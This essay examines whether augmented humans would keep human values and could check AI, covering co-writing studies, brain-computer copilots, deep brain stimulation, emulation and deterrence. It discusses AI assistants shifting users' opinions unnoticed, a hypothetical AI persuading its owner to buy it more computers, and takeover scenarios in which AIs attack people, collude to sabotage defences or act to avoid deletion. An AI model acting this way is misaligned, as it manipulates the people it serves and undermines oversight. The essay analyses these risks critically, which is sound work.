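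*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 co-writing sessions, suggests why a warning might fail. Writers often began judging the assistant's suggestions before they had finished forming their own ideas, and then elaborated on whatever it had proposed. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but in practice people may not edit much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs on political questions, based on their own ratings, notes or drafts, and were asked to edit the text until it expressed their opinion. They changed the paragraphs only 23 per cent of the time, and most changes were small. Some of the paragraphs were presumably accurate already, so the figure doesn't show how often people settled for an opinion that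 wasn't theirs.

### How long it lasts and how deep it goes

The co-writing experiments measured opinions shortly after a single session, so they can't show whether the change lasts. Studies of conversations with AI followed people for longer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had 2,190 Americans talk to GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average and hadn't recovered two months later. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect on political opinions remained after a month. Changes in political opinion may fade faster because friends and news reports keep reinforcing the old view.

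We also can't estimate the effect of years of use by adding up sessions. If each session moved a person's opinion of social media by 0.22 standard deviations, a hundred sessions would move it by 22, which is more than anyone's opinion can change. The shifts might stop after a few sessions or continue for years, and no experiment has tested which.

A bigger problem for premise 3 is that a person's opinions can change without their final values changing. Suppose a father believes that social media is good for his daughter, and an assistant talks him out of it. He now wants to take away her phone because he cares whether she is happy, which is also why he let her have it. Views on the death penalty are closer to values, though even those often rest on a belief about whether executions deter murderers. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to ask people what they would want if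 everyone agreed on the facts, and ask again months later. None of these experiments did that. The study of moral advice came closest, but it asked for a judgement straight after the advice.

So premise 1 looks true for opinions, and premise 3 is untested for values. Even so, Ana would buy the system more computers if it convinced her that its theorems would soon lead to a cure for her son.

### A copilot for the brain

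The closest connection between a person and an AI is a brain-computer interface that links the two. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Johannes Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one. Four people, one paralysed from the waist down, each wore a cap of electrodes that recorded brain activity through the scalp. A decoder, made of a neural network and a filter that smoothed its output, turned the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm.

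These signals are noisy, so the researchers added a second AI, the copilot. For the cursor, it inferred the user's probable target from the decoded movements and helped steer towards it. For the arm, it used a camera to find blocks on a table and helped pick them up and put them down. With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He also moved the blocks to their assigned places, which he couldn't do without it.

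Engineers often describe shared control of this kind with a weighted average:

movement = (1 − α) × decoded command + α × copilot's command

When α is 0 the person does all the steering, and when it is 1 the machine does. But α is a poor guide to who chose an action. If the machine does 90 per cent of the steering and always heads for the block Ana wants, she has still chosen the block, much as a passenger chooses where a taxi goes.

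The trouble starts when the machine has to guess. Suppose Ana wants the red block, and the decoder reads her signal as 60 to 40 in favour of red. The copilot has noticed that she usually picks blue, and before reading the signal it gives blue an 80 per cent chance. Combining the two by Bayes' rule, the chance that she wants blue is

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

and the arm fetches the blue one. The copilot has made the best guess it could, and it has overruled her. If she shrugs and uses the blue block, it also gains another example of her choosing blue.

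One way to test whether an action was a person's own choice is to ask what would have happened if the person had wanted something else. If the arm would have fetched the blue block whatever Ana wanted, the choice wasn't hers. Lee and colleagues could check their system's accuracy because they had told the participants which targets to aim for. Someone using such a device at home would have no independent record of what she wanted before the copilot began to help, and the co-writing experiments suggest that she might not remember it accurately.

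### Changing what a person wants with a current

Lee's system only reads from the brain. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is the longest-used technology that writes to it. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses, most often to treat Parkinson's disease.

Deep brain stimulation can apparently change what someone likes. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch man who was being treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music and mostly listened to the Rolling Stones and Dutch songs. Some months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio and soon wanted to listen to nothing else. Whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

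In a more serious Dutch case, published by Leentjens and colleagues in 2004, a man with severe Parkinson's disease could move when his stimulator was on, but he was manic and doctors judged him unable to make decisions about his care. With it off, he could think clearly but couldn't get out of bed. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They could ask him then because switching off the device restored his ability to think clearly. Ana's colleagues could do the same only if she could still follow the question with her implant disconnected.

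Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Schüpbach and colleagues reported that 19 of 29 patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation. But in *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), by de Haan and colleagues, many patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder said that DBS had made them more like themselves, because the illness no longer got in the way. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed the literature in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018) and found that much of the philosophical discussion rested on very few first-hand studies. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also change personality, so it's often unclear whether the electrodes caused a change.

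These cases make it plausible that an implant could alter someone's desires, but they don't show that it would do so in a machine's favour. The pulses contained no information about Johnny Cash. An AI that could send specific signals to specific neurons might steer a person far more precisely, but *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that researchers can't yet study this in people because the technology is too immature and the ethical problems are too great.

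### Who decides in a merged mind

Suppose an implant could connect a person to an AI system. Working alone, Ana solves 5 hard problems a year and the system solves 1,000. Once connected, they solve 1,010, and Ana's employer announces that humans are keeping up with AI. But removing the system would reduce the total by 1,005 problems, while removing Ana would reduce it by 10. The announcement mainly describes what the AI can do. The person connected to it helps a little in this example, and in other cases might slow it down.

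Supporters of merging can reply that the part that does most of the thinking needn't be the part in charge. *Alignment as Neural Integration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares AI to the brain's division of labour. It proposes building AI as another layer of thinking directed by the limbic system, a set of older brain regions involved in emotion and motivation. On this view, Ana's cortex already does most of her planning to satisfy wants that come from elsewhere, and the AI would play the same role as her cortex.

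The comparison depends on the quality of the link. The essay acknowledges that the brain has dedicated circuits that detect when something matters to the organism and redirect its attention, and that a chat window has nothing equivalent. The taxi passenger stays in charge because she knows where she wants to go and can see when the driver takes a wrong turn. If the driver also recommends the destinations, and she believes she thought of them herself, she is much less in charge.

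Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns part of this worry into a simple model. It compares BCIs with brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells and added to the user's own. The key assumption is that any processing that determines whether consent is valid has to happen in the user's brain. Call the natural brain's capacity Φ_H. The brain also has to handle everything it exchanges with the machine, so that flow can't exceed Φ_H either. The user's capacity to consent therefore obeys

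consent capacity ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H)

where g rises with both the brain's capacity and the flow. The machine's own power doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A chip a thousand times faster would let Ana and her implant make far more decisions, but she couldn't properly agree to any more of them.

Organoids would raise this ceiling because Kitamura counts them as part of the brain, but Kitamura also assumes that larger organoids threaten the user's identity more. A hybrid therefore does better in the model. To gain 10 units of capacity, a user might add 4 units of tissue and 6 of machine, and so take on the identity risk of 4 units instead of 10. But only the tissue raises the capacity to consent, so a user who wants more of that capacity has to accept more identity risk. Kitamura also assumes that a BCI carries no identity risk, which is hard to reconcile with the case of the man who came to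 love Johnny Cash's music.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that safety should come from designing the human and the AI as one cognitive system in which each constrains the other, rather than requiring one to control the other. People would keep setting goals and making value judgements, while AI contributed pattern recognition and rapid inference. They warn of "cognitive surrender", where a person hands over judgement without thinking about it.

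They suggest two ways to measure how tightly a person and an AI are coupled. The first is the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how much knowing one tells you about the other. But this measure is symmetric, so it would be just as high if the person obeyed the AI as if the AI obeyed the person. The second is how far a person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This is more useful, and the co-writing experiments measured something close to it. Their results are a problem for the proposal, because the value judgements that Gutoreva and colleagues want to reserve for people are the kind an assistant might shift without anyone noticing.

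### Whether anyone would be left to converge

A person who merges with an AI might also cease to exist rather than survive with different values. D. Scott Phoenix told the TED 2026 conference that people will eventually accept brain chips, much as they accepted smartphones, because their colleagues will have them. The philosopher Susan Schneider opposes the idea that humans have to merge with AI to survive and calls that logic "very twisted" (SoylentNews, 2026).

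Schneider gave her main reason in *Artificial You* (2019). If you are your brain, or at least can't exist without it, then replacing enough of it with chips kills you, even if what remains talks like you. If you are instead a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, a large enough upgrade destroys the pattern. A computer could also run two copies of the pattern, and they couldn't both be you. Schneider doesn't claim to know which theory is right, but she argues that someone who buys a radical upgrade in order to survive may be replaced by a successor instead.

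This is a strong objection to replacing the brain but a weaker one to adding to it. An implant that leaves Ana's neurons alone doesn't destroy her brain, and people survive large changes in their memories and ways of thinking between the ages of five and fifty. Neither theory sets a precise limit on how much or how fast a person can change and still survive.

The extended-mind reply goes further. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other visitors. If minds already extend into notebooks, connecting a person's mind to an AI extends that person and doesn't have to replace them.

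But Otto wrote the notebook himself. Clark and Chalmers stress that he trusts its entries automatically and that he consciously accepted each of them in the past, though they aren't sure the second condition is necessary. An AI that produces new opinions meets the first condition but not the second. If we do count the AI as part of Ana, then whenever it changes her priorities, we have to say that she changed her own mind, even if her son no longer comes first.

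### Teaching the machine from the brain

The connection could also make the AI more like Ana. *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for BCIs published this October, distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which constrains AI from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which couples it directly to human values. Pugnet expects control to work for only a few more years and proposes using brain signals as training data, so that an AI can learn what people value directly from their brains instead of inferring it from what they write. Thorsten Zander, who co-founded a company that develops devices for reading mental states, goes further in Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, calling this work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem".

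A small version of such a connection already exists in simulation. *Учёные научили ИИ получать обратную связь об ошибках напрямую из мозга человека* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a system from the Korean institute KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia that uses scalp recordings to distinguish two kinds of mistake. An assistant that brings coffee when you wanted water has the wrong goal, while one that walks to the kitchen tap when there is a bottle on the table has the right goal but a poor method. The two mistakes produce different patterns of brain activity, which the system uses to decide whether to revise its goal or its plan. Such an assistant could greatly help someone who can't speak after a stroke.

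Getting from wanting water to having values would be much harder. The signal records a reaction to something the person has noticed, so it misses flaws they haven't noticed, as do the human ratings used to train chatbots. Other brain data are even less related to values. The Neuro-Alignment Gauge, a project described on Foresight Institute's *Ninon Lizé Masclef* page, compares AI models with the way brains represent visual images. But two people can picture the same house even if one wants to live in it and the other wants to burn it down.

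A person's reaction can also differ from what they would endorse. When the system tells Ana that her proof has a gap, her brain will probably register something unpleasant, even though she wants to be told. An AI that learned from that reaction would learn not to point out gaps. To learn from her considered opinion instead, it would have to ask her for it in words after she had calmed down. If it had been finishing her thoughts for years by then, some of that opinion might have come from the AI.

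## Whether an augmented human would keep human values

Before anyone taught a machine from Ana's brain, they would want to know whether her values had survived the augmentation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they would, within limits. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs don't. Their argument is roughly:

1. People care about one another largely because of how human brains and emotions work.
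2. Modest augmentation leaves that brain architecture and those emotions in place.
3. So modestly augmented people would go on caring about others.

They add that the smartest people alive have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. The orthogonality thesis weakens the hope that a clever machine will be kind, but it is mildly reassuring about augmented humans, because it implies that a woman who loves her son needn't stop loving him when she gets better at mathematics.

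The argument depends on the augmentation being "modest". Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who are one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann and could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence without becoming one. They think any problems with these people would be manageable if they start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in an institution with good incentives. They still think it is reasonable to worry that such a group might seize power. If Ana matched a superintelligence, she would be far outside these limits, and their argument would hardly apply to her.

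### Augmenting the wrong people

Premise 1 is true of most people but not everyone. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that developers should align AI systems with human preferences, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Some critics of augmentation go further and argue that nearly every human mind contains some cruelty and some wish for power, and that extra intelligence would multiply both.

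The pooled studies of psychopathy and mental ability give little evidence that intelligence makes people crueller. But greater ability can still let a cruel person do more harm.

If one person in a hundred would abuse great power, a group of 100 people chosen at random for augmentation would have only a 37 per cent chance of containing no abusers. If a test of altruism rejected nine out of ten would-be abusers and a tenth of everyone else, a group of 100 chosen from those who passed would have an 89 per cent chance. Screening could therefore help a great deal, but it has to work on people who know what the examiners are looking for and who might, for example, spend a year volunteering in order to seem altruistic.

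Screening is also hard to combine with genetic augmentation, because nobody can observe altruism in an embryo. Benson-Tilsen considers genetic methods the most feasible route to large gains. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he assumes that these methods would be open to everyone, since restricting them to good people would be largely impractical and ethically fraught. An institution could wait for the augmented children to grow up and then recruit the kind ones, but it would have no control over what the others did.

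### Wishes that no longer fit the world

A kind person who becomes much more capable might have trouble working out what her kindness requires. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes a similar problem for machines. An agent's goal may refer to things in its ontology, which is its model of what the world contains. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might define a target temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, so the agent has to work out what its goal now means.

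De Blanc's worked example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, but it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's method gives each new place *s* a value based on how well it corresponds to each old place *o*:

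new value of *s* = sum over all *o* of P(*o* given *s*) × old value of *o*

To find these probabilities, de Blanc's program searched for a translation between the two models that made their predictions of what the agent would see and where each step would take it match as closely as possible. The new ends matched the old ends, and the places next to the new ends matched the places next to the old ones. The new middle place matched the old second and third places about equally. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1, and every other place had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

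If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same probabilities would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The agent would then place some value on standing in the middle, which was not part of its original goal. Another method of translation might give a different number, and de Blanc describes his own method as ad hoc.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, applied the idea to people in *Ontological crisis in humans*. Dai argued that human values refer to a simple model of the world consisting of oneself, other people and "dumb matter". In that model, pain works like a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels.

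A comment under the post applies this to brain emulation. Suppose Ana believes that everyone should have an equal vote, and a company then makes a thousand running copies of one man. She has to decide whether he has one vote or a thousand, and whether the answer changes as the copies start to disagree. Her belief in equality doesn't settle either question, because she formed it when each body had one mind.

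Another commenter replied that learning that apples are made of atoms hadn't made them any harder to eat. In Dai's view, this is because people keep their everyday model of the world and use physics only when they need a better prediction, so they never have to translate their values into the terms of physics. But Dai doubts that this would keep working in a world of copied people and merged minds, where an emulated Ana could be one of the copies.

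In another online discussion, someone argued that greater intelligence would change a person's *umwelt*, the world as that person's senses and concepts present it. The writer wants other people to get what they wish for, but a much more precise understanding of reality might show that "a wish" is a confused idea. The writer would then have to decide, more or less arbitrarily, what they had meant by it, and so wouldn't trust even a superintelligent version of themselves. Someone else replied that it would be odd for a more capable version of a person to do worse by that person's own values. That is a good reply if the values are already clear, but the first writer worried that the values would need rewriting first.

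### Unfamiliar situations

Human values might also fail in strange situations even if nobody had to translate them. Machine-learning systems often make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to expect human values to be different. If people gained great power very quickly, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might give "essentially random answers". Dai worried mainly about what well-meaning AIs could do to people, but augmentation could put Ana in the same position.

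Dai has also imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Would it be all right to turn off the game if you saved it first? What if you never intended to restart it, or if identical creatures were living in other copies of the game? Most people have strong feelings about killing, but those feelings developed in a world where nobody could save a copy of the victim.

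People have some protection against such mistakes, because their feelings and their reasoning can check each other. Someone whose theory of society implies that a whole class of people should die may feel that this is monstrous and reconsider the theory. But feelings and reasoning can both be wrong in the same way, and augmentation could upset the balance between them. If Ana's reasoning improved enormously while her emotions stayed the same, she would become better at arguing herself out of feelings she couldn't defend. Under premise 2 she keeps her human emotions, but that may not be enough if she disregards them.

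This is a reason to augment people slowly. After each small gain, Ana could spend a few years living with other people and finding out which of her new conclusions were mistakes.

### Whether humans would agree with one another

Even if Ana kept her values and made them more consistent, other people might not want her to act on them without limit. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether even humans would agree with one another after careful reflection. He is responding to Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values could create a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the future repeats a single perfect experience forever because its designer left out boredom. In another, people have wonderful lives in simulations but lose contact with reality. Carlsmith points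 out that some of his friends have values that would allow such futures.

Differences like these may not matter much in ordinary life. Classical utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. The table uses invented numbers. The classical score is happiness minus suffering, and the negative utilitarian score counts only suffering.

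| Situation | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A town today | 20 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| The town with better painkillers | 20 | 4 | 16 | −4 |
| A galaxy full of bliss | 1,000,000 | 10 | 999,990 | −10 |
| An empty galaxy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian would both vote for the painkillers, which improve the score by six points under either view. But if either could rearrange the galaxy, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian would empty it of sentient life.

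Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's messy collection of motives could develop in many directions as the AI reflects. Observation can correct its false predictions but not its bad goals. Carlsmith replies that human motives are messy too, so the same argument should make us worry about people. Taken to its limit, the argument would mean that a person couldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after a book had slightly changed their mind.

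Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many humans would create far better futures than a paperclip-making machine would. He takes the comparison to show that much of the danger comes from assuming that any single agent has unlimited power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody gets to impose theirs on everyone else.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that an AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. According to LessWrong's page of the same name, the AI would predict our wishes if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would then look for the desires on which these improved people converged. If Carlsmith is right that nobody has yet shown that human values converge on reflection, the AI might find very few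 such desires.

Augmentation would carry out part of this procedure on a real person. Ana would know more and think faster. But the operation wouldn't make her more like the person she wished she were, and if few others had it, she would grow further apart from most people.

### Losing interest in the old life

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond present human limits, would estrange them from much of what they had valued. In his view, the value of an experience depends partly on what kind of being has it. Some relationships and achievements that matter greatly to humans would matter little to a being with vastly greater abilities.

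Ana might love playing chess with her brother because they both play badly. Once she is augmented, she can tell by the sixth move how each game will end, and he can't follow the subjects she would rather talk about. She still cares about him, but they have lost an activity they valued. If this happened with most of her friends, she might still value kindness but have fewer reasons to spend time with anyone.

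One reply is that children also outgrow things. A ten-year-old who loves hide-and-seek might dislike how adults spend their weekends, but few adults want to be children again. But children usually grow up alongside others who are changing in similar ways, and Ana might not. The comparison is more reassuring if many people are augmented in similar ways together. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, so he could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the first few steps, though their reasons for caution are very different.

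### More capable but not wiser

Benson-Tilsen supports augmentation, but he has collected the best reasons he could find to think it would make AI more dangerous, though he doesn't endorse all of them. One is that augmentation might make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child might do little damage if he also gained an adult's self-control, but could cause a disaster without it.

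"Wisdom" can mean many things. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, a forum post, uses it mainly for good moral reflection and philosophical caution. Suppose that someone could measure this and found that its correlation with IQ was 0.3. The number is purely illustrative. If the relationship follows a straight line, then for a person whose IQ is *z* standard deviations above the mean,

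expected wisdom = 0.3 × *z*

Someone with an IQ 7 standard deviations above the mean, the level Benson-Tilsen hopes many people will reach, has an expected wisdom only 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If both traits follow a bell curve, a person with that level of wisdom would still be wiser than about 98 per cent of people. But only about one in seven million people with that IQ would be as exceptional in wisdom as in intelligence.

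The straight line may not hold at such high IQs, where nobody has any data. The calculation also treats augmented people like people who naturally have very high IQs, but raising someone's IQ might affect their wisdom differently. If the correlation exists because good schools improve both traits, changing a person's genes might raise their IQ without making them wiser. But if intelligent people become wiser by noticing their own mistakes, raising their intelligence should also increase their wisdom somewhat. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for this second result, since they think sufficiently augmented researchers might learn to catch themselves rationalising.

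How much wisdom a person needs depends on how much power she has. Someone wiser than 98 per cent of people would be wise enough for most jobs but might not be with far more power, just as a sensible teenager may be safe on a bicycle but dangerous in a lorry.

An institution could try to select for wisdom as well as intelligence. Under the same assumptions, the wisest of a thousand people at that IQ would be about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean in wisdom. But the institution would need a good test of wisdom, and one commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay objects that none exists. Until someone develops one, augmentation programmes will probably aim at IQ, which they can measure.

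Another commenter points out that several million people probably have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. The commenter takes this as evidence that intelligence contributes little to strategic judgement. The evidence is weak, since many of them may have considered the dangers and disagreed about them, or may care more about something else.

High intelligence could also make poor judgement harder to correct. Benson-Tilsen worries that people who are always the cleverest in the room may become overconfident and stop taking advice. Others might be less able to tell when an augmented person was mistaken or lying. An early group of augmented people might stay close together and share blind spots.

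### Comparing the routes

*Biological superintelligence*, a forum post, claims that humanity could avoid the alignment problem entirely by basing superintelligence on the human brain. Its proposal covers emulations, implants, bioengineered brains and AI systems that are only roughly brain-like. Those AI systems needn't be copies of anyone, so there may be no person whose values they could preserve. The main ways of augmenting actual people also carry quite different risks.

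| Route | What could change values | What could limit the change |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection and germline editing | Unknown effects of an unusual genome, an isolated childhood | A human upbringing, about twenty years in which to notice problems |
| Gene editing in adults | Changes to many genes in a working brain, perhaps permanent | An established character, friends who knew the person before |
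| Brain implants | Effects on motivation, influence from a connected AI | Switching off the device, if the person can cope without it |
| Brain emulation | Missing biology, great speed, copying, direct editing | Backups, running at normal speed |

Embryo selection can't cause value drift in the strict sense, because an embryo has no values. What matters is which values the child grows up to hold. Benson-Tilsen warns that society may be worse at passing on its ethics to children who are very unlike anyone before them, and that persecution could make such children antisocial. But if the gain in intelligence is small, parents and teachers would be raising someone much like the clever children they already know.

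Emulation looks like the most dangerous route, although it is the only one that begins by copying a complete adult mind. The copy could be wrong from the start. An emulation of Ana with the same gaps as today's simulations of a fly's brain might have her memories but not her attachment to her son.

Even if the copy were accurate, its speed could cause problems. An emulated Ana running a thousand times faster than normal would live through more than eight years in a three-day weekend. Nobody outside could keep up a conversation with her, so she might spend those years without friends to tell her she was becoming strange. Her operators could also edit her mind and test the changes on copies until they found a version that agreed with them. And she would be living as software among her own copies, and Dai expects human values to hold up poorly in situations like that.

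Careful operators could use the same technology to reduce these risks. They could run Ana at normal speed, give her company and save a copy of her from the first day. Later, they could run that copy and ask what it thought of the person Ana had become.

### Telling drift from growth

The saved copy might disapprove, but that wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong. Value drift is a change in what a mind wants that it would not have endorsed beforehand, and moral growth can look much the same. John Newton, who later wrote the words of "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s and, by his own account, had no qualms about the trade at the time. In 1788, by then a clergyman, he published a pamphlet condemning it. His younger self would probably have seen the change as weakness.

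A better test is whether the earlier person would approve of the change after understanding the reasons for it. Newton might have passed this test if he had spent a few weeks listening to the people in his ship's hold. The test becomes harder for Ana the better her augmentation works, because her earlier self may not be able to follow the reasons. A simplified explanation might win her approval by leaving out what she would have objected to. Dai raises a related problem with AI, that it is unclear how to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

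Increasing Ana's ability in small steps would help, since at each stage she could judge a successor whose thinking she could mostly follow. But if 95 per cent of what she values survives each of 20 steps, only about 36 per cent is left at the end, even though she may have approved every step. The original Ana, or a saved copy of her, would need to judge the whole change as well as the latest step.

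Her brother could also help. He might not understand her new theory of justice, but he could notice whether she still kept her promises and still told him things he didn't want to hear. He would be good at catching a crude change in her character, but if she had become a skilled liar, he would probably miss the change.

Researchers could learn more by comparing Ana with other augmented people. If she and a monk from a very different tradition had different procedures and separately reached the same unexpected moral conclusion, that would be some evidence that they had discovered something. If they had the same implant, the implant might have caused them to agree.

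## Whether augmented humans would act as a counterweight to AI

If Ana's values survived the procedure, other people might want her to act as a counterweight to AI, meaning an agent or group able to limit what AI systems do. She could do this as a rival or as an overseer. As a rival, she would be strong enough to deter an AI from harming people, or to defeat it if it tried. As an overseer, she would examine an AI's plans and stop the bad ones, much as a building inspector can halt work on a tower he couldn't have designed.

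An augmented human who oversees an AI needs the AI, or the company running it, to show her its work and accept her decisions, just as a building inspector has authority only because builders obey the law. One who acts as the AI's rival doesn't need anyone's cooperation, but she needs far more power.

### The case for keeping pace

Musk hopes brain implants will let humans keep pace with AI, mainly so that they can rival it. ITPro's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with AI to survive* reports that he told a 2017 summit in Dubai that computers process a trillion bits per second while people manage about 10. He thought a fast enough connection to the brain might produce a symbiosis that "maybe solves the control problem". In August 2024, Ma (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* that this symbiosis was still Neuralink's long-term goal.

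By Musk's figures, an implant that made people a thousand times faster would still leave them a hundred million times slower than the machine. A faster connection would let Ana give an AI more instructions, but that helps only if the AI follows them.

The technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb set out a fuller argument in *We have to Upgrade* (2023):

1. AGI seems inevitable.
2. Humans as they are now will lose control soon after it arrives.
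3. Keeping such a system aligned with what people care about will be very hard.
4. Even if premise 2 or 3 is wrong, people aren't wise enough to handle so much power.
5. So the future will go well for humans only if they become superintelligent too.

Premise 4 gives a reason to doubt the conclusion, because if cruel people with obedient AIs would be a disaster, cruel people with superintelligent brains could be one too. McCaleb recognises this and wants people to become wiser as they become more capable, but he doesn't know how to make that happen.

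He also doubted that there would be enough time for augmentation. In 2023 he guessed that upgrading people would take about 15 years and that they would stay in control for about six. One commenter replied that enhanced humans would keep up with AGI for only "a few weeks or months", because developers would go on improving the AI while the brain stayed much the same. The commenter expected that a person joined to such a system would soon contribute so little that the pair would basically be an AI, and concluded that augmentation would have to help early, by improving people's decisions about the first powerful systems. The commenter also saw little sense in giving an untrusted AI direct access to human brains, and added that a helpful AI could listen to what people said.

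Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, also favours merging with AI, but his main worry is monopoly. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he describes nine Twitter polls in which most people preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting any single group control it. He doubts that many AIs could keep one another in check for long. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70 per cent of a central part of Ethereum's network, and people had to make a deliberate effort to bring its share below 45 per cent. If one AI pulled far ahead of the others and of humans, nobody could push it back. Even if the AIs stayed in balance, people might live among them as pets.

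Buterin suggests bringing humans closer to machines in stages, first with better tools, then with brain-computer interfaces and improvements to the brain, and eventually with uploaded minds. He argues that people who gave feedback at each step of a decision would be less inclined to leave high-level planning to AI.

But if the leading AI can outpace the other AIs, it can outpace Ana too. Waiting for her feedback at every step would also slow her side down, while an AI that consulted nobody could keep going. The merged humans could keep up only if someone restrained the independent AIs, which is what the merged humans were supposed to do.

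### What a rival needs

Ana could deter AIs by her own strength only if she were roughly as capable as they are, fast enough to respond to them, willing to resist them, and had enough allies to cover every place they act.

Genetic methods could supply some of the ability, though probably not enough to match AI and probably not in time. They would not make people think faster. Suppose that 5,000 augmented adults each think as well as an AI does, but the AI has 100,000 copies running a hundred times faster. The copies can do as much work as ten million of these adults, or 2,000 times as much as the 5,000. Emulation could close much of that gap, because operators could also copy and speed up an emulated human mind.

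None of the routes to augmentation makes someone want to resist AI, and the two that might add the most speed could weaken that desire. An AI connected to Ana's brain might gradually change her opinions about AI, and an emulated Ana, living at great speed among her own copies, might lose touch with the people she was supposed to protect.

A weaker party can sometimes hold back a stronger one by controlling something it needs. A few dozen harbour pilots can close a large port by refusing to work. People who control the electricity supply to data centres have similar leverage over AIs, even without augmentation. Ana might use that leverage better, for example by noticing earlier when to use it. But the leverage would disappear once the AIs could run their own power stations.

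### Making an attack too risky

Buterin later argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people could deter an AI without being able to beat it. He was responding to a scenario in which AIs become superhuman by 2027 and, in one ending, kill nearly everyone by 2030 with engineered diseases. He argued that cleaner indoor air, fast detection of new pathogens and stronger immune defences could stop many diseases from spreading, and that better software could close many security holes. Each person would also have a loyal local AI to help them resist manipulation. An attack might still do terrible damage, but a high chance of even partial failure could discourage an AI that already had a lot to lose.

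A small calculation shows when this would work. Let 1 be everything the AI wants, and let *v* be the share it can expect if it behaves peacefully. If a successful attack would bring it everything and a failed one nothing, the AI gains by attacking only when

chance of success > *v*

An AI that expects to get 60 per cent of what it wants through peace will attack if its chance of success is 95 per cent, but not if defences reduce that chance to 50 per cent. An AI that expects its owners to delete it next week has almost nothing to gain from peace, so even a 5 per cent chance of success would tempt it. Deterrence therefore depends on how people treat the AI as well as on how well they defend themselves.

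Buterin's plan also requires that the leading AI doesn't control everyone's physical security, can't hack all the defences at once and can't persuade people that they don't need any. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 scenario's authors, doubts in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that these conditions would hold. He points out that in the ending Buterin criticises, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He also fears that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose. Tom Davidson replied that six months might not matter much, since building the physical infrastructure for a takeover or a defence would take years. Another commenter, abramdemski, noted that the best AIs would be designing the defences. If they were working together against people, they could make sure that the crucial defences never quite worked.

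Augmented humans could be useful even if they were much weaker than the AIs. Ana could help design an air filter without relying on an AI whose loyalty nobody could verify, or check an AI's filter design for flaws.

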